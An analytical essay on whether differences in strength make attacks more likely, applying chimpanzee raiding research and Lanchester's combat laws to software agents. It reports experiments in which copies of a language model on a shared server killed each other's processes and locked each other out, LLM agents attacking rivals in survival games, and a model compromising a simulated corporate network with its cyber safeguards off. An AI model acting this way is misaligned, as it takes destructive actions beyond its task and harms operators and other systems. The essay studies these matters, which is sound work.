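# Whether capability asymmetry predicts aggression among interacting artificial agents

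## The question and the terms it needs

An artificial agent is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents now often share environments such as servers, software projects and markets, and their goals sometimes conflict. Biologists and political scientists have argued for decades about whether a difference in strength between two sides makes an attack more likely. The same question now arises for software. Answering it requires careful definitions, because "strength" and "aggression" each cover several things, and one can increase while another decreases.

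Suppose two equally strong groups of agents, A and B, share 100 hours of computing time, 50 hours each, and any hour one group uses is unavailable to the other. If A tried to shut B down, it would succeed half the time, the winner would keep all 100 hours, and A would lose about 20 hours of work in the struggle. A can expect 50 − 20 = 30 hours from attacking. It already has 50, so it has no reason to attack. Then A finds a command that disables B's processes 95 times in 100 and takes 2 hours of work. A can now expect 95 − 2 = 93 hours from attacking, which is more than the 50 it already has.

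B can make the same calculation as A. If A attacked, B would keep about 5 hours on average, and fewer after repairs, so B does better to give A 94 hours in advance and keep 6. If A accepts, there is no attack, but B is still far worse off than before.

### Strength, position and cost

Capability asymmetry is a difference between two sides in their ability to harm, disable or coerce each other. It is easiest to measure between whole groups, such as forty agents against ten, or a stronger model against a weaker one. But whole groups seldom meet. If two agents from the group of forty meet six from the group of ten on the same server, the smaller group has the advantage there. Local imbalance is this difference between the parties that meet. It matters a great deal for chimpanzees, whose communities split into small parties that change membership through the day, a pattern known as fission-fusion.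 A lone male from a large community can therefore meet several males from a small one.

Attack cost is what the attacker expects to lose by attacking. For an animal this is mostly injury, while for a software agent it is the time taken from its own task, the computing resources it spends, and any later response from the victim, the victim's allies or a human operator. Greater strength usually lowers attack cost, but not always. A strong group may leave a weak one alone if the weak one keeps backups and can retaliate later, and a weak agent that attacks first may lose nothing.

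Attacking can also be easy for both sides at once, because the available technology favours attackers. Political scientists discuss this as the offence-defence balance. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, compared what a state can expect from attacking a rival with what it can expect from defending against that rival's attack. Technology or geography that raises the value of attacking relative to defending shifts the balance towards offence, while a wide stretch of water between two countries shifts it towards defence. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, instead used the ratio of what an attacker must spend on forces to take territory to what the defender has spent on the forces it has deployed. Under either definition, the balance describes the situation both sides face rather than one side's lead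 over the other.

Fearon argued that a state that masters an innovation before its rivals changes the balance of power without necessarily changing the offence-defence balance. His example is the tank. Tanks are usually thought to have given the offence an advantage in the 1930s, when Germany had worked out how to use them and most other armies had not. Decades later, NATO and the Warsaw Pact both had tanks and knew how to use them, and the defence is usually thought to have dominated on that front.

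Making attack easier for everyone may have different effects from making it easier for one side. In Fearon's reading, European wars were rarer between 1815 and 1914, when they tended to be short and decisive, than between 1648 and 1789, when armies wore each other down for years. When attack is easier, total defeat becomes more likely as well as total victory, so rulers have more reason to stay at peace. This history hardly settles the matter, because it covers one continent and much besides military technique changed with the French Revolution. But it is a good reason not to treat evidence about technology that favours attack as evidence about unequal strength.

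Software agents can be in the same position. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company's researchers told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At the start, none knew that the others existed. Over four hours they killed each other's processes and disabled each other's accounts. Their goals clashed, and any of the three could do this to the other two, so attacking took little effort and there was no capability gap between them.

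### Attacking, fighting and taking

"Aggression" is just as loose a word. The attack rate is how often an agent starts an attack when it could. Mutual fighting is conflict in which both sides use force. Extraction is using position or threats to take a larger share from a weaker side without a fight.

Suppose that groups A and B meet 100 times while they are equal. A attacks in 10 of the meetings, and B fights back each time. After A gets its command, it attacks in 30 of 100 meetings and disables B's agents before they can respond. Attacks have tripled, while mutual fights have fallen from 10 to none. Now suppose instead that B gives in before every meeting. There are no attacks or fights, but A's share rises from 50 hours to 94. In both cases, an observer who counted only fights would conclude that the asymmetry had brought peace.

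In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), two language models with identical options chose each round between attacking and doing nothing. The first attack ended the game. When the models could not exchange messages, 52 of 80 games ended in an attack. In 25 of those games only one model attacked, and in 27 both attacked in the same round. When the models could exchange messages, the total fell to 34 because simultaneous attacks dropped from 27 to 7. One-sided attacks did not fall, going from 25 to 27.

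Extraction can occur even when agents cannot attack each other. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a simulation in which language-model agents draw on a shared resource. In its unequal versions, one dominant agent has the advantage of moving after the rest, when it can see how much they have taken and take from what remains.

How a conflict ends can also be a misleading measure of aggression. Anthropic sorted 120 runs per model by whether the conflict ended in force, in passivity (all but one agent gave up), in a truce, or not at all. With Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models at the time, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In some of those runs, though, an agent had locked the others out and later undone it. Classifying runs by their endings counts these as peaceful even though they included an attack.

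### The imbalance-of-power hypothesis and its rivals

Primatology offers the clearest statement of the idea that unequal strength leads to attack. In 1991 Joseph Manson and Richard Wrangham proposed that variation in subgroup size could by itself have created imbalances large enough to favour lethal raiding among early humans, even before they had weapons. Wrangham (1999), in *Evolution of Coalitionary Killing*, set out the full imbalance-of-power hypothesis. He proposed that two conditions are together necessary and sufficient for coalitions to kill neighbours: the groups are hostile to each other, and the imbalance between two parties is large enough that one can attack the other "with impunity". Under these conditions, the hypothesis holds, natural selection favours a tendency to hunt and kill rivals when the risk to the attackers is low enough.

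The hypothesis requires hostility as well as a gap in capability, so it does not apply to agents whose goals do not clash, however large the gap. Strong agents that ignore weak ones refute it only if they had something to fight over. In *Born to Live*, the anthropologist R. Brian Ferguson, a critic of the hypothesis, quotes another formulation of Wrangham's from the same year that omits hostility and requires only that the aggressor perceive an opponent as vulnerable. Perception matters because agents act on the strength they believe they face, so a gap that neither side can detect should have no effect on who attacks.

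The hypothesis needs some adjustment to apply to software. It concerns a tendency that selection builds up over generations. Artificial agents have no such ancestry, so any tendency to attack when the risk is low must come from their training or instructions. Impunity also depends less on an imbalance of power. A chimpanzee attack is safe when the attackers greatly outnumber the victim. On a server, attacking first may be enough, since an agent that has just lost its account is poorly placed to retaliate. If so, either of two equally capable agents could attack with impunity, which Wrangham's second condition does not account for.

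Two other bodies of theory suggest different answers. Contest theory, the study of how rivals decide how hard to fight, suggests that evenly matched opponents fight hardest, because a side that can see it will lose does better to give way. According to bargaining theory, both sides lose something by fighting, so there is normally a way to divide what is in dispute that both prefer to a fight, and rational sides should settle on it whatever their strengths.

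| What should happen as the gap widens | Attacks by the stronger side | Mutual fighting | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance of power, given hostility | Rise | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Even opponents fight hardest | No clear prediction | Falls | Rises if the weaker side gives way |
| Rational sides settle | No change | No change | Rises |

These expectations are partly compatible, because attacks can become more common while fights become rarer if the victims are too weak to fight back. They conflict over the first column, where the imbalance-of-power hypothesis predicts a rise and bargaining theory, in its simplest form, predicts no rise.

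### Measuring aggression in artificial agents

One of the two main kinds of artificial agent that researchers have worked with is trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to gain more of it. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of such agents on a game called Gathering. The agents move around a grid and earn one point for each apple they collect. They can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Gathering is a sequential social dilemma, a game played over many steps in which individual gain is set against the common good.

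Leibo and colleagues measured aggression by counting how often agents fired and dividing by the time both were in play, since an agent alone on the grid has nobody to attack. The measure is sensible, but it doesn't distinguish starting a fight from answering one. When both agents had learned aggressive policies (rules for choosing actions), they typically took turns removing each other. Both would score high, and so would a lone aggressor with a passive victim.

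A language-model agent is a large language model, already trained on a great deal of text, that chooses actions in an environment or a game. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) gave each model a written description of its surroundings on a grid and a list of possible actions: move, stay, reproduce, share energy, or attack another agent and take its energy. The prompt did not tell the model to survive. At every step, the model also wrote its reasoning and a note to itself that lasted three steps.

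In one test, two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food available. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, attacked in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from the same year, never attacked and shared its energy in 83.3% of trials under the ordinary prompt. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, so the exact values mean little. Still, GPT-4o's attack rate changed greatly with the wording alone, since the two agents were equally strong throughout.

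Recent work has begun to combine the two kinds of agent. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), the players in Gathering follow policies that a language model wrote.

### What would confirm or refute the claim

Most of these experiments put equal agents against each other. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* notes the same of earlier language-model simulations of shared resources, in which every agent has the same role, actions and information. Results from equal agents can still bear on whether attack requires an imbalance. The starving pairs attacked without an imbalance, which counts against extending that part of Wrangham's claim from animals to software.

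Testing whether imbalance makes attack more likely requires a different experiment, which would keep the resource, the rules and the conflict between the agents' goals fixed, widen the difference in strength, and record who attacks first. The claim holds for those agents if the stronger side attacks more often as it stands to lose less by attacking, and fails if its attack rate stays flat even though it has something to gain and can see that it would win with few losses.

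Such a test can still mislead if the experimenter strengthens only one agent. This widens the gap, but it also makes that agent more capable than any agent in the game was before, and it might attack more against any opponent. Leibo and colleagues found a similar effect in Gathering, where agents with larger neural networks fired more even though neither side had an advantage. Their explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples and takes a larger network. In Wolfpack, a hunting game in which cooperation was the harder skill, larger networks made the agents more cooperative.

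Anthropic's results also vary by model when there is no capability gap between the agents. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. These models differ in more than capability, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of capability. It does show that the presence of a newer model is not enough to attribute a change in aggression to a capability gap.

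The experimenter therefore has to set each side's capability separately, and run weak agents against weak ones, strong against strong, and strong against weak. If strong agents attack weak ones no more often than they attack each other, the capability gap is not causing their attacks.

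## How superior numbers make an attack cheap

Suppose an agent comes across a rival that holds something it wants, and the two cannot make a deal, perhaps because they have no way to communicate. The agent can attack or move on. On average, attacking pays if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of winning, V is the value of the prize and C is the attack cost. The prize is whatever the attacker would gain beyond what it already has, and the cost includes anything it would lose if the attack failed. Offers and threats complicate the comparison, because an attacker may get more by waiting if its rival can buy it off.

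In the dispute over computing time, A stood to win B's 50 hours. The command that disabled B raised A's expected winnings from 25 hours to 47.5. It also cut A's expected losses, including the risk to its own 50 hours, from 45 hours to 4.5, which accounted for most of the improvement in A's expected outcome.

Extra fighters also raise p and lower C. They leave V unchanged, or reduce each attacker's share of it if they have to divide the prize. But p cannot go above 1. Eight attackers are almost certain to beat a lone defender, so a ninth barely raises p. After that, extra attackers matter because they reduce the attackers' losses, by an amount that depends on how the two sides fight.

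### Duels and gang attacks

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for the losses in a battle. Biologists have since applied them to ants, birds, lions and chimpanzees. In *Fight the power*, Johnson and MacKay (2015) derive each of his two laws from different assumptions about which fighters can reach which opponents.

The linear law applies to battles fought as one-on-one duels. *Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes how the spare members of the larger group stand aside until an opponent becomes free. At any moment, each side has the same number of fighters, l, engaged. If each attacker has skill a and each defender has skill b, attackers fall at the rate b × l and defenders at the rate a × l. The ratio of attacker losses to defender losses is therefore b to a, however many fighters are waiting. If the two sides are equally skilled, the attackers lose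 n fighters in killing n defenders.

A lone defender that fights attackers one at a time, with even odds in each fight, has a one in two chance of beating the first, a one in four chance of beating the first two, and so on. Those chances add up to about one dead attacker on average, whether the group has eight members or eighty.

The square law covers fights in which everyone can strike at once. If m attackers face n defenders, attackers now fall at the rate b × n and defenders at the rate a × m. Dividing the first rate by the second gives dm/dn = bn/am, or am dm = bn dn. Adding up these small changes from the starting numbers m₀ and n₀ gives

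a(m₀² − m²) = b(n₀² − n²)

A side's fighting strength is its skill multiplied by the square of its numbers. If m₀ attackers fight a smaller group of n₀ equally skilled defenders until no defenders remain, the attackers finish with √(m₀² − n₀²) fighters. Eight attackers who kill one defender finish with √63, or about 7.94, so they lose about 0.06 fighters on average.

| Equal fighters, fought to the end | Larger side's loss, square law | Larger side's loss, linear law |
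|---|---|---|
| 8 against 1 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 8 against 2 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 8 against 3 | 0.58 | 3 |
| 8 against 6 | 2.71 | 6 |

If the prize is worth half a fighter, the eight would accept one death in every two attacks to get it. They win all of these fights under both laws, so only their losses differ. Under the square law, attacking a lone rival is worthwhile because they lose only 0.06 of a fighter, less than the 0.5 the prize is worth. Attacking two rivals is also worthwhile, but attacking three or six is not. Under the linear law, none of these attacks is worthwhile, because defeating even a lone rival loses them a whole fighter.

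If the six are scattered and the eight meet them one at a time, the eight lose a total of only 0.38 fighters under the square law, compared with 2.71 when the six stand together. Only the local imbalance differs between the two cases. Under the linear law, the eight lose six fighters either way.

Superior numbers reduce each attacker's own risk just as sharply. Johnson and MacKay calculate that if a side outnumbers equally strong opponents by k to 1 and kills them all, each of its members has a 1/k chance of dying under the linear law and roughly a 1/(2k²) chance under the square law. At 3 to 1, that is one in three against one in 18. Individual risk matters because a group attack needs volunteers, and each member would rather leave the danger to the others. Under the linear law, doubling the number of attackers halves each one's risk, but if they divide the prize it also halves each one's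 share, so the attack is no more tempting. Under the square law, the risk falls to about a quarter while the share still only halves, so the attack becomes more tempting.

Skill counts for less when several fighters can attack one opponent at once. Johnson and MacKay give an example in which one side's fighters are 30% better and the other side has 20% more of them. The better fighters win under the linear law but lose under the square law, because 1.2 squared is 1.44, which is more than 1.3. Under the square law, fighters would have to be more than nine times as effective to beat three times their number.

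### Where the square law holds

In Wyoming in 1867, about a thousand Sioux warriors attacked 26 soldiers and a handful of armed civilians inside a corral of wagons. Johnson and MacKay write that the warriors eventually advanced on foot up a narrow ravine, where the men in front blocked the aim of those behind, while several soldiers could fire at each man who emerged. The attackers withdrew after some hours. The ravine had kept a force 25 times as large from using its numbers, though the soldiers also had the advantage of new breech-loading rifles.

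Outnumbered commanders usually look for ground like that. This may be why, as Johnson and MacKay concede, there is little evidence for the square law from real battles. Early work supported the square law, but later studies found that the linear law usually fits land and air battles better.

They base their case for the square law on small raids instead. A hundred people facing three hundred can form a line or stand back to back, but one person facing three can't, even though the ratio is the same. Bare-handed attackers do get in each other's way, and perhaps only three or four can reach a victim at once. If four of the eight attackers can strike at a time, the loss in the one-victim example rises from 0.06 to about 0.13, still well below the value of the prize.

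Johnson and MacKay argue that most deadly fighting in human evolution pitted many against few, as it does among chimpanzees. If so, natural selection would have favoured people who judged a group's strength by the square of its size. If deadly fights had mostly been duels or evenly matched battles, people should instead judge a group's strength in direct proportion to its size. As indirect evidence, they note that chimpanzees have small canine teeth for a primate and that men are not much larger than women, as one would expect if numbers had mattered more than individual weapons and muscle. But weaker competition between men for mates could also explain the small difference in size between the sexes. And the premise that deadly fights were mostly lopsided comes from the imbalance-of-power hypothesis itself. The square law explains why attackers would have suffered few losses in such raids,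 but it can't show that the raids were common.

### A threshold for chimpanzees

Wilson, Britton and Franks (2002), in *Chimpanzees and the mathematics of battle*, used the square law to model when wild chimpanzees should enter a contest with strangers. The model fitted data from experiments in which the animals heard recorded calls. When each side had several individuals, it predicted that chimpanzees in that population should enter a contest only if they outnumbered the other side by about 1.5 to 1.

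The 1.5-to-1 threshold is a model's prediction for one population, not a cut-off observed in real attacks. In *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, Lemoine, Samuni and colleagues (2022) treat it as consistent with the finding that parties needed at least three males to approach a single simulated intruder. The agreement is loose, since two males already outnumber one intruder by more than 1.5 to 1.

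The ratio that justifies an attack should also depend on the prize. At 1.5 to 1, a square-law fight to the last defender would kill about a quarter of the attackers, which is a heavy loss for some extra territory. Fewer attackers die in real encounters because defenders can run and attackers can break off. But an attacker that expected a fight to the end, and valued its share of the prize at a twentieth of its own life, should wait for an advantage of more than 3 to 1.

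Total group size is a poor substitute for these ratios. *Effect of Group Size and Individual Characteristics on Intergroup Encounters in Primates* (Majolo, de Bortoli Vizioli and colleagues, 2020) combined 52 studies covering 31 species. When two groups met, the larger was more likely to win, as expected if numbers raise p. But larger groups did not have a significantly higher proportion of aggressive encounters, possibly because members of a large group find it easier to leave the fighting to others. The analysis also did not measure the local imbalance or record who attacked first. It compared each group's own size with the share of its encounters in which the two sides exchanged aggression, including threats.

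### How often a party meets a much weaker one

Chimpanzees, bonobos and human foragers all live in fission-fusion communities. Whether raiding can succeed there depends mainly on how often parties of very unequal strength meet, which depends on how much party sizes vary and how much individuals differ in strength.

If two communities always form parties of four males, every meeting is four against four, and neither side can ever attack at low risk. If a party is instead equally likely to have any number of males from one to seven, the average is still four, but one side outnumbers the other by at least 3 to 1 in about 29% of meetings. Each community has the advantage in half of those.

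Larger communities can form larger parties. If one community's parties range from one to 14 members while the other's range from one to seven, the larger community has a 3 to 1 advantage in about 31% of meetings and the smaller one has it in 7%. A difference in community size therefore changes how often each side has the advantage, although the smaller community still has it sometimes.

Differences in individual strength, or skew, can produce the same effect without any difference in numbers. If a few males are three times as strong as the rest and strengths add up, two of them have a 3 to 1 advantage over two ordinary males. Skew matters most in small parties, because differences in strength tend to average out in large ones.

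Bonobos live in communities of this kind but do not raid, which is hard to explain from these distributions alone. The reason may be that females join the defence. If they do, three male attackers who find one male and two females face three opponents instead of one, and counting only males underestimates how many would fight back.

Human raiders who surprise unarmed people have an enormous advantage in fighting ability for a few minutes, even if they are no more numerous and would be no stronger in an open battle. A minor raid may need only a small party. In a major raid, several bands of the same community join forces, so the attackers create the imbalance instead of waiting for a lucky meeting.

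### What changes for software agents

The condition p × V > C applies to any agent that weighs gains against losses. Lanchester's equations are harder to apply to artificial agents, because they assume that each fighter can do a limited amount of harm per minute and that those attacked fight back until they are defeated.

On a server, an agent with authority over other agents' processes can stop fifty of them almost as easily as one, and none of them can respond once stopped. Extra attackers add nothing if one of them already has that authority. If they are still looking for a weakness, they can search in parallel, which shortens the search but does not reduce the total cost of the computing.

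An animal that is good at injuring others is usually also good at protecting itself, because grappling and biting serve both purposes. But a model that is excellent at finding weaknesses in other systems may run on a badly protected machine, so the more capable agent can be the easier one to attack.

A chimpanzee community that loses an adult male has to wait for another to be born and grow up. An operator, or an agent with enough access, can start more copies of an agent in minutes, so the size of a party depends on the computing resources available to run it. The defender can add copies too, and the advantage may go to whichever side has more computing resources.

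Backups reduce an attacker's losses, since it can restore the copies it loses. The defender's backups also reduce what the attacker can gain. In the dispute over computing time, A's attack used up 4.5 hours and could win B's 50. If B can restore itself after two hours, A gains at most two hours, so attacking would leave A worse off even though it is as likely to win as before.

For a software agent, the attack cost comes to roughly

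C = r + q × R

where r is the computing and time it spends, q is the chance that someone traces the attack, and R is the cost of the response. A human operator who shuts down the offending agents can make R very large, and it makes little difference to the operator whether eight copies attacked or eighty. More copies may even raise q, since each one leaves its own traces.

### The price of one attack

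The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives a current figure for r. The institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, ran three OpenAI models against Zero Energy, the hardest simulated company network it has built. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

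*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Greater capability thus affected both sides of the condition. It raised p from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success on every run with the two later models, and r fell by about 60% from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra.

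The test conditions in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) favoured the attacker. The models ran with their cyber safeguards off, no security team was watching or responding, and the network was smaller than most corporate ones. The models had no login credentials or internet access, but a setup error gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute had intended, and they effectively began as an intruder who already has a foothold.

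The $168 covers only r, in a setting where q × R was zero. Suppose an attacker had an even chance of being traced and the response would cost it $10,000. Its expected cost would be $5,168, compared with $5,429 at the older model's $429, so the large fall in computing cost would reduce the total by only 5%.

The evidence of progress on q is weaker. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, the model succeeded in 52% of evasion tasks on average, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the score for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. This does not contradict the institute's result, because the two evaluations used different targets and the institute's models started with extra access.

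A low price creates a capability gap only if one rival has the model and the other lacks it or has a more restricted version. OpenAI's release rules allow for such a gap. Thesis9 reports that the company gives the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller group of approved security users, and monitors how they use it.

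## Whether chimpanzee attacks follow local superiority

The imbalance-of-power hypothesis is based largely on observations of chimpanzees, which still provide much of the evidence for it. Male chimpanzees stay for life in the community where they were born, and groups of them occasionally walk silently to the edge of their territory and sometimes into the next one. Watts and Mitani report in *Boundary patrols and intergroup encounters in wild chimpanzees* that most attacks on neighbours happen on these patrols, and that males tend to attack only when they greatly outnumber their targets. If local superiority causes the attacks, patrols should also leave evenly matched neighbours alone and usually attack those they greatly outnumber.

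### Who kills whom

*Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies* (Wilson, Boesch and colleagues, 2014) pools five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and four communities of bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relative. It counts 152 killings by chimpanzees. Observers saw 58 of these and inferred another 41 from strong evidence, such as a body covered in bite wounds. The other 53 were only suspected, often because a healthy animal had disappeared. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In 62 of the 99 observed or inferred killings, the victim came from another community.

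Counts of the adults and adolescents on each side are available for 30 of the killings between communities. In these cases, the attackers outnumbered the defenders by a median of eight to one. A typical attacking party had nine males, while the typical party under attack had none, because the target was most often a mother with an infant.

The killers usually had a large local advantage, as the hypothesis predicts. But the same pattern could appear even if chimpanzees ignored numbers when deciding whether to attack. Suppose patrols of nine males meet ten lone strangers and ten parties of nine, and attack every time. The lone strangers die, while the larger parties fight back or get away. Every killing then has a ratio of nine to one, even though the patrols attacked both groups equally often. To find out whether superiority makes an attack more likely, researchers also need to know how many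 meetings at each ratio ended without an attack.

*Chimpanzee Raiding* uses the usual definition of lethal raiding, in which a party leaves its core range to find and try to kill "strongly outnumbered and isolated" neighbours. This definition excludes attacks on equal parties, so a list of raids can't show whether numerical imbalance affects attacks.

### Do people cause the killing?

Some critics of the hypothesis, including R. Brian Ferguson, argue that chimpanzees kill because people have disturbed them by cutting down forest, hunting, spreading disease or handing out food. If so, the killings would be weak evidence of what natural selection favoured.

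Wilson and colleagues tested whether human impact or an evolved strategy better explains killings by chimpanzees. For each community, they measured human impact by whether researchers had regularly fed the animals, the size of the protected area, and a disturbance score. They also included three variables that should matter if killing is an evolved strategy: whether the chimpanzees were eastern or western, the number of adult males, and the population density. They fitted 16 statistical models to the number of killings and compared how well each accounted for the data, with a penalty for complexity. The best model used only the number of males and density, and had 6.8 times as much support as the model with all three measures of human impact.

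Killing was most frequent at Ngogo, in Uganda's Kibale National Park, where the forest is relatively undisturbed and researchers never fed the chimpanzees. There were no killings at Bossou in Guinea, the site that people had altered most.

This is good evidence against human disturbance as the main cause. It is less clear which of the adaptive variables matters. Ngogo had both unusually many males and unusually many killings, and when the researchers left it out, only density still had a clear effect. When they added the suspected killings or the bonobos, only the number of males had one. Neither variable measures local imbalance. A community with more males can form larger patrols, but its males also have more rivals for mates. Higher density may simply mean more meetings with neighbours.

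The presence of researchers could still affect the results. Researchers spend years getting a community used to them, but its neighbours are often still afraid of humans. Lemoine and colleagues point out that this fear may disrupt the neighbours' cooperation and give the studied community an advantage when the two meet. The 2014 comparison didn't test for this.

### Calls from a hidden loudspeaker

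Playback experiments let researchers stage an encounter and record the response, even if the animals do nothing. In Kibale, researchers hid a loudspeaker in a community's territory and played the pant-hoot, a long-distance call, of an unfamiliar male. The National Wildlife Federation's *Thinking Like a Monkey* reports that females stayed silent and even moved away. Males alone or in pairs also kept quiet, but groups of three or more screamed and rushed towards the sound.

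The simulated intruder was always a single male, so the strength of one side stayed fixed while the other varied. This is close to the test the hypothesis needs, but the researchers didn't decide which males travelled together, so males in large parties may have been bolder for other reasons. The chimpanzees found nobody to attack, so the experiment measured only their willingness to approach.

In a similar experiment in the Taï forest of Côte d'Ivoire, described in *Vocal, gestural and locomotor responses of wild chimpanzees*, Herbinger, Papworth and colleagues played the calls of males from the listeners' own community, neighbours, and strangers from a community about 70 kilometres away. When the chimpanzees heard a stranger, they stayed silent in seven of 20 trials, and they commonly called back only if at least three adult males were present. But when they heard a neighbour, they called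 back in 20 of 22 trials, however many males were in the party.

Perhaps chimpanzees already know roughly how many males their neighbours have, whereas one unfamiliar call could mean that a whole new group has arrived. The experiment could also have missed an effect of numbers on responses to neighbours, because none of the three communities had more than three adult males, which limited how much party strength could vary.

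*Ecological and social factors affect the occurrence and outcomes of intergroup encounters* (Wilson, Kahlenberg and colleagues, 2012) analysed 120 natural encounters over 15 years involving Kanyawara, another community in Kibale. In 85% of them, the two sides only heard each other. The Kanyawara chimpanzees were more likely to call back and to approach the strangers when their party had more males. They were less likely to call back when the food at stake was more valuable, and less likely to approach when mates were more valuable. The paper concluded that resources affect when groups meet, but that the decision to escalate depends mainly on numbers.

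In the condition p × V > C, the value of the prize seems to matter little at the time. But the prize may be territory rather than the fruit in one tree. Driving neighbours away can win land that feeds a community for years, and the value of that land is about the same whether or not the males are in a good tree when they hear a call. Males with food or mates at hand also have more to lose by leaving. The Kanyawara result is evidence against the idea that chimpanzees fight over nearby food or mates, but not against the idea that they compete for territory.

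Patrols at Taï and Ngogo behaved much the same way. According to Lemoine and colleagues, those that approached intruders tended to be larger and to have more adult males than those that retreated. This is stronger evidence than the ratios in the killings, because it includes patrols that backed off. But it mostly concerns the size of one party. In a dense forest, the chimpanzees and the people following them may not know how many are on the other side.

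### What the attackers gain

Between 1998 and 2008 the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups, 13 of them in an area to the northeast. In 2009 they moved into that area, which enlarged their territory by 6.4 square kilometres, or 22%.

Wood, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression*, compared births and infant deaths before and after the move. Females had 15 infants in the three years before it and 37 in a three-year period that began eight months after the chimpanzees started using the new land, to allow for pregnancy. The chance that an infant would die before age three fell from 41% to 8%. They estimated that a female who lived to 50 would have 7.4 offspring that survived to three under the later conditions, compared with 2.2 under the earlier ones.

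The proportion of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion than before, so a more productive forest does not appear to explain the extra births. The births were also not replacements for infants that had died, since fewer infants were dying. More land per animal probably left females better fed, and having fewer hostile neighbours may have reduced attacks on infants.

These are large benefits, but they come from one expansion by one community, with no similar community that stayed put for comparison. The numbers are also small, since those death rates amount to roughly six infant deaths among 15 births before the expansion and three among 37 after. The finding supports the idea that killing neighbours can benefit a community, but it is weaker evidence about what makes a patrol attack on a particular day.

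A strong community may also gain land without killing anyone. Lemoine, Boesch and colleagues (2020), in *Group dominance increases territory size and reduces neighbour pressure in wild chimpanzees*, followed four communities at Taï for up to 20 years. Larger communities had larger territories and faced less pressure from neighbours, measured by how often and how far inside their territory the groups met. The two sides never saw each other in 281 of the 384 encounters. Larger communities may therefore have gained some of their extra land through extraction, as weaker neighbours kept away from a group they could hear. Total group size predicted territory size better than the number of males did, probably because females at Taï help to defend the territory.

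### The Ngogo split

After its expansion, the Ngogo chimpanzee community had almost 200 members, making it the largest that scientists had studied. It then split into two groups, and the smaller group began killing members of the larger one. Aaron Sandel, an anthropologist at the University of Texas at Austin, and his colleagues described the split in the journal Science in April 2026.

Sciency Thoughts' summary, *Lethal conflict during the fission of a Chimpanzee group* (2026), describes a chimpanzee community that had contained loose Western and Central clusters for two decades. About 29% of the chimpanzees changed cluster each year, and males from both clusters hunted and patrolled together. On 24 June 2015, a Western party approached a Central party near the middle of the territory. The parties would normally have mingled, but Sandel told Scientific American (*Two hundred chimpanzees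 are embroiled in a ‘civil war’*) that the Western chimpanzees went quiet when they heard the others and then ran away, and the Central chimpanzees chased them.

The clusters avoided each other for the next six weeks. By 2017 they were using largely separate areas and patrolling against each other, and by 2018 they were two groups with no social ties between them.

| After the split | Western | Central |
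|---|---|---|
| All members | 83 | 107 |
| Males over 12 | 10 | 30 |
| Females over 12 | 22 | 39 |
| Recorded lethal attacks on the other group, 2018–2024 | 24 | 0 |

News reports disagree about how badly the Western group was outnumbered. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World's Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) gives totals of 83 and 107, while ScienceBlog's *Chimpanzee Civil War Rewrites What We Know About Violence* puts the disadvantage at "roughly three to one". The second figure fits the count of males over 12 and is the better guide to the groups' strength, because males do most of the fighting.

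The 24 attacks killed at least seven adult males and 17 infants. In every attack that observers saw, several Western chimpanzees took part while patrolling in Central territory. Another 14 adult and adolescent Central males disappeared between 2021 and 2024 without showing signs of illness, so the true toll may be much higher. Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) reports that the confirmed killings alone amount to 3,376 deaths per 100,000 Central chimpanzees per year. The median for other chimpanzee populations is about 100.

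The Western group had ten males and the Central group had 30, so group size would have predicted the wrong attackers. The hypothesis, however, concerns the relative size of the parties that meet. Ten Western males patrolling together would outnumber a party of three Central males by more than three to one, but would have no numerical advantage over a party of ten. Several attackers took part each time, which makes a local advantage likely, but confirming it would also require the number of defenders at each attack.

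Sandel and his colleagues think the Western group made up for its smaller numbers through closer social bonds. But if researchers infer that the smaller side was more cohesive just because it won, no result could count against the hypothesis.

The Ngogo data partly avoid this problem, because observers had been recording since 1998 which chimpanzees groomed each other and travelled together. Three males who later formed the core of the Western group stayed together even when they changed clusters, and a cluster made up only of future Western males first appeared in 2014, before the first hostile meeting. Someone could have used those records to predict which side would be better at joint attacks, but the published accounts don't mention anyone doing so. One case also isn't enough to separate the effect of cohesion from the effects of other differences between the groups.

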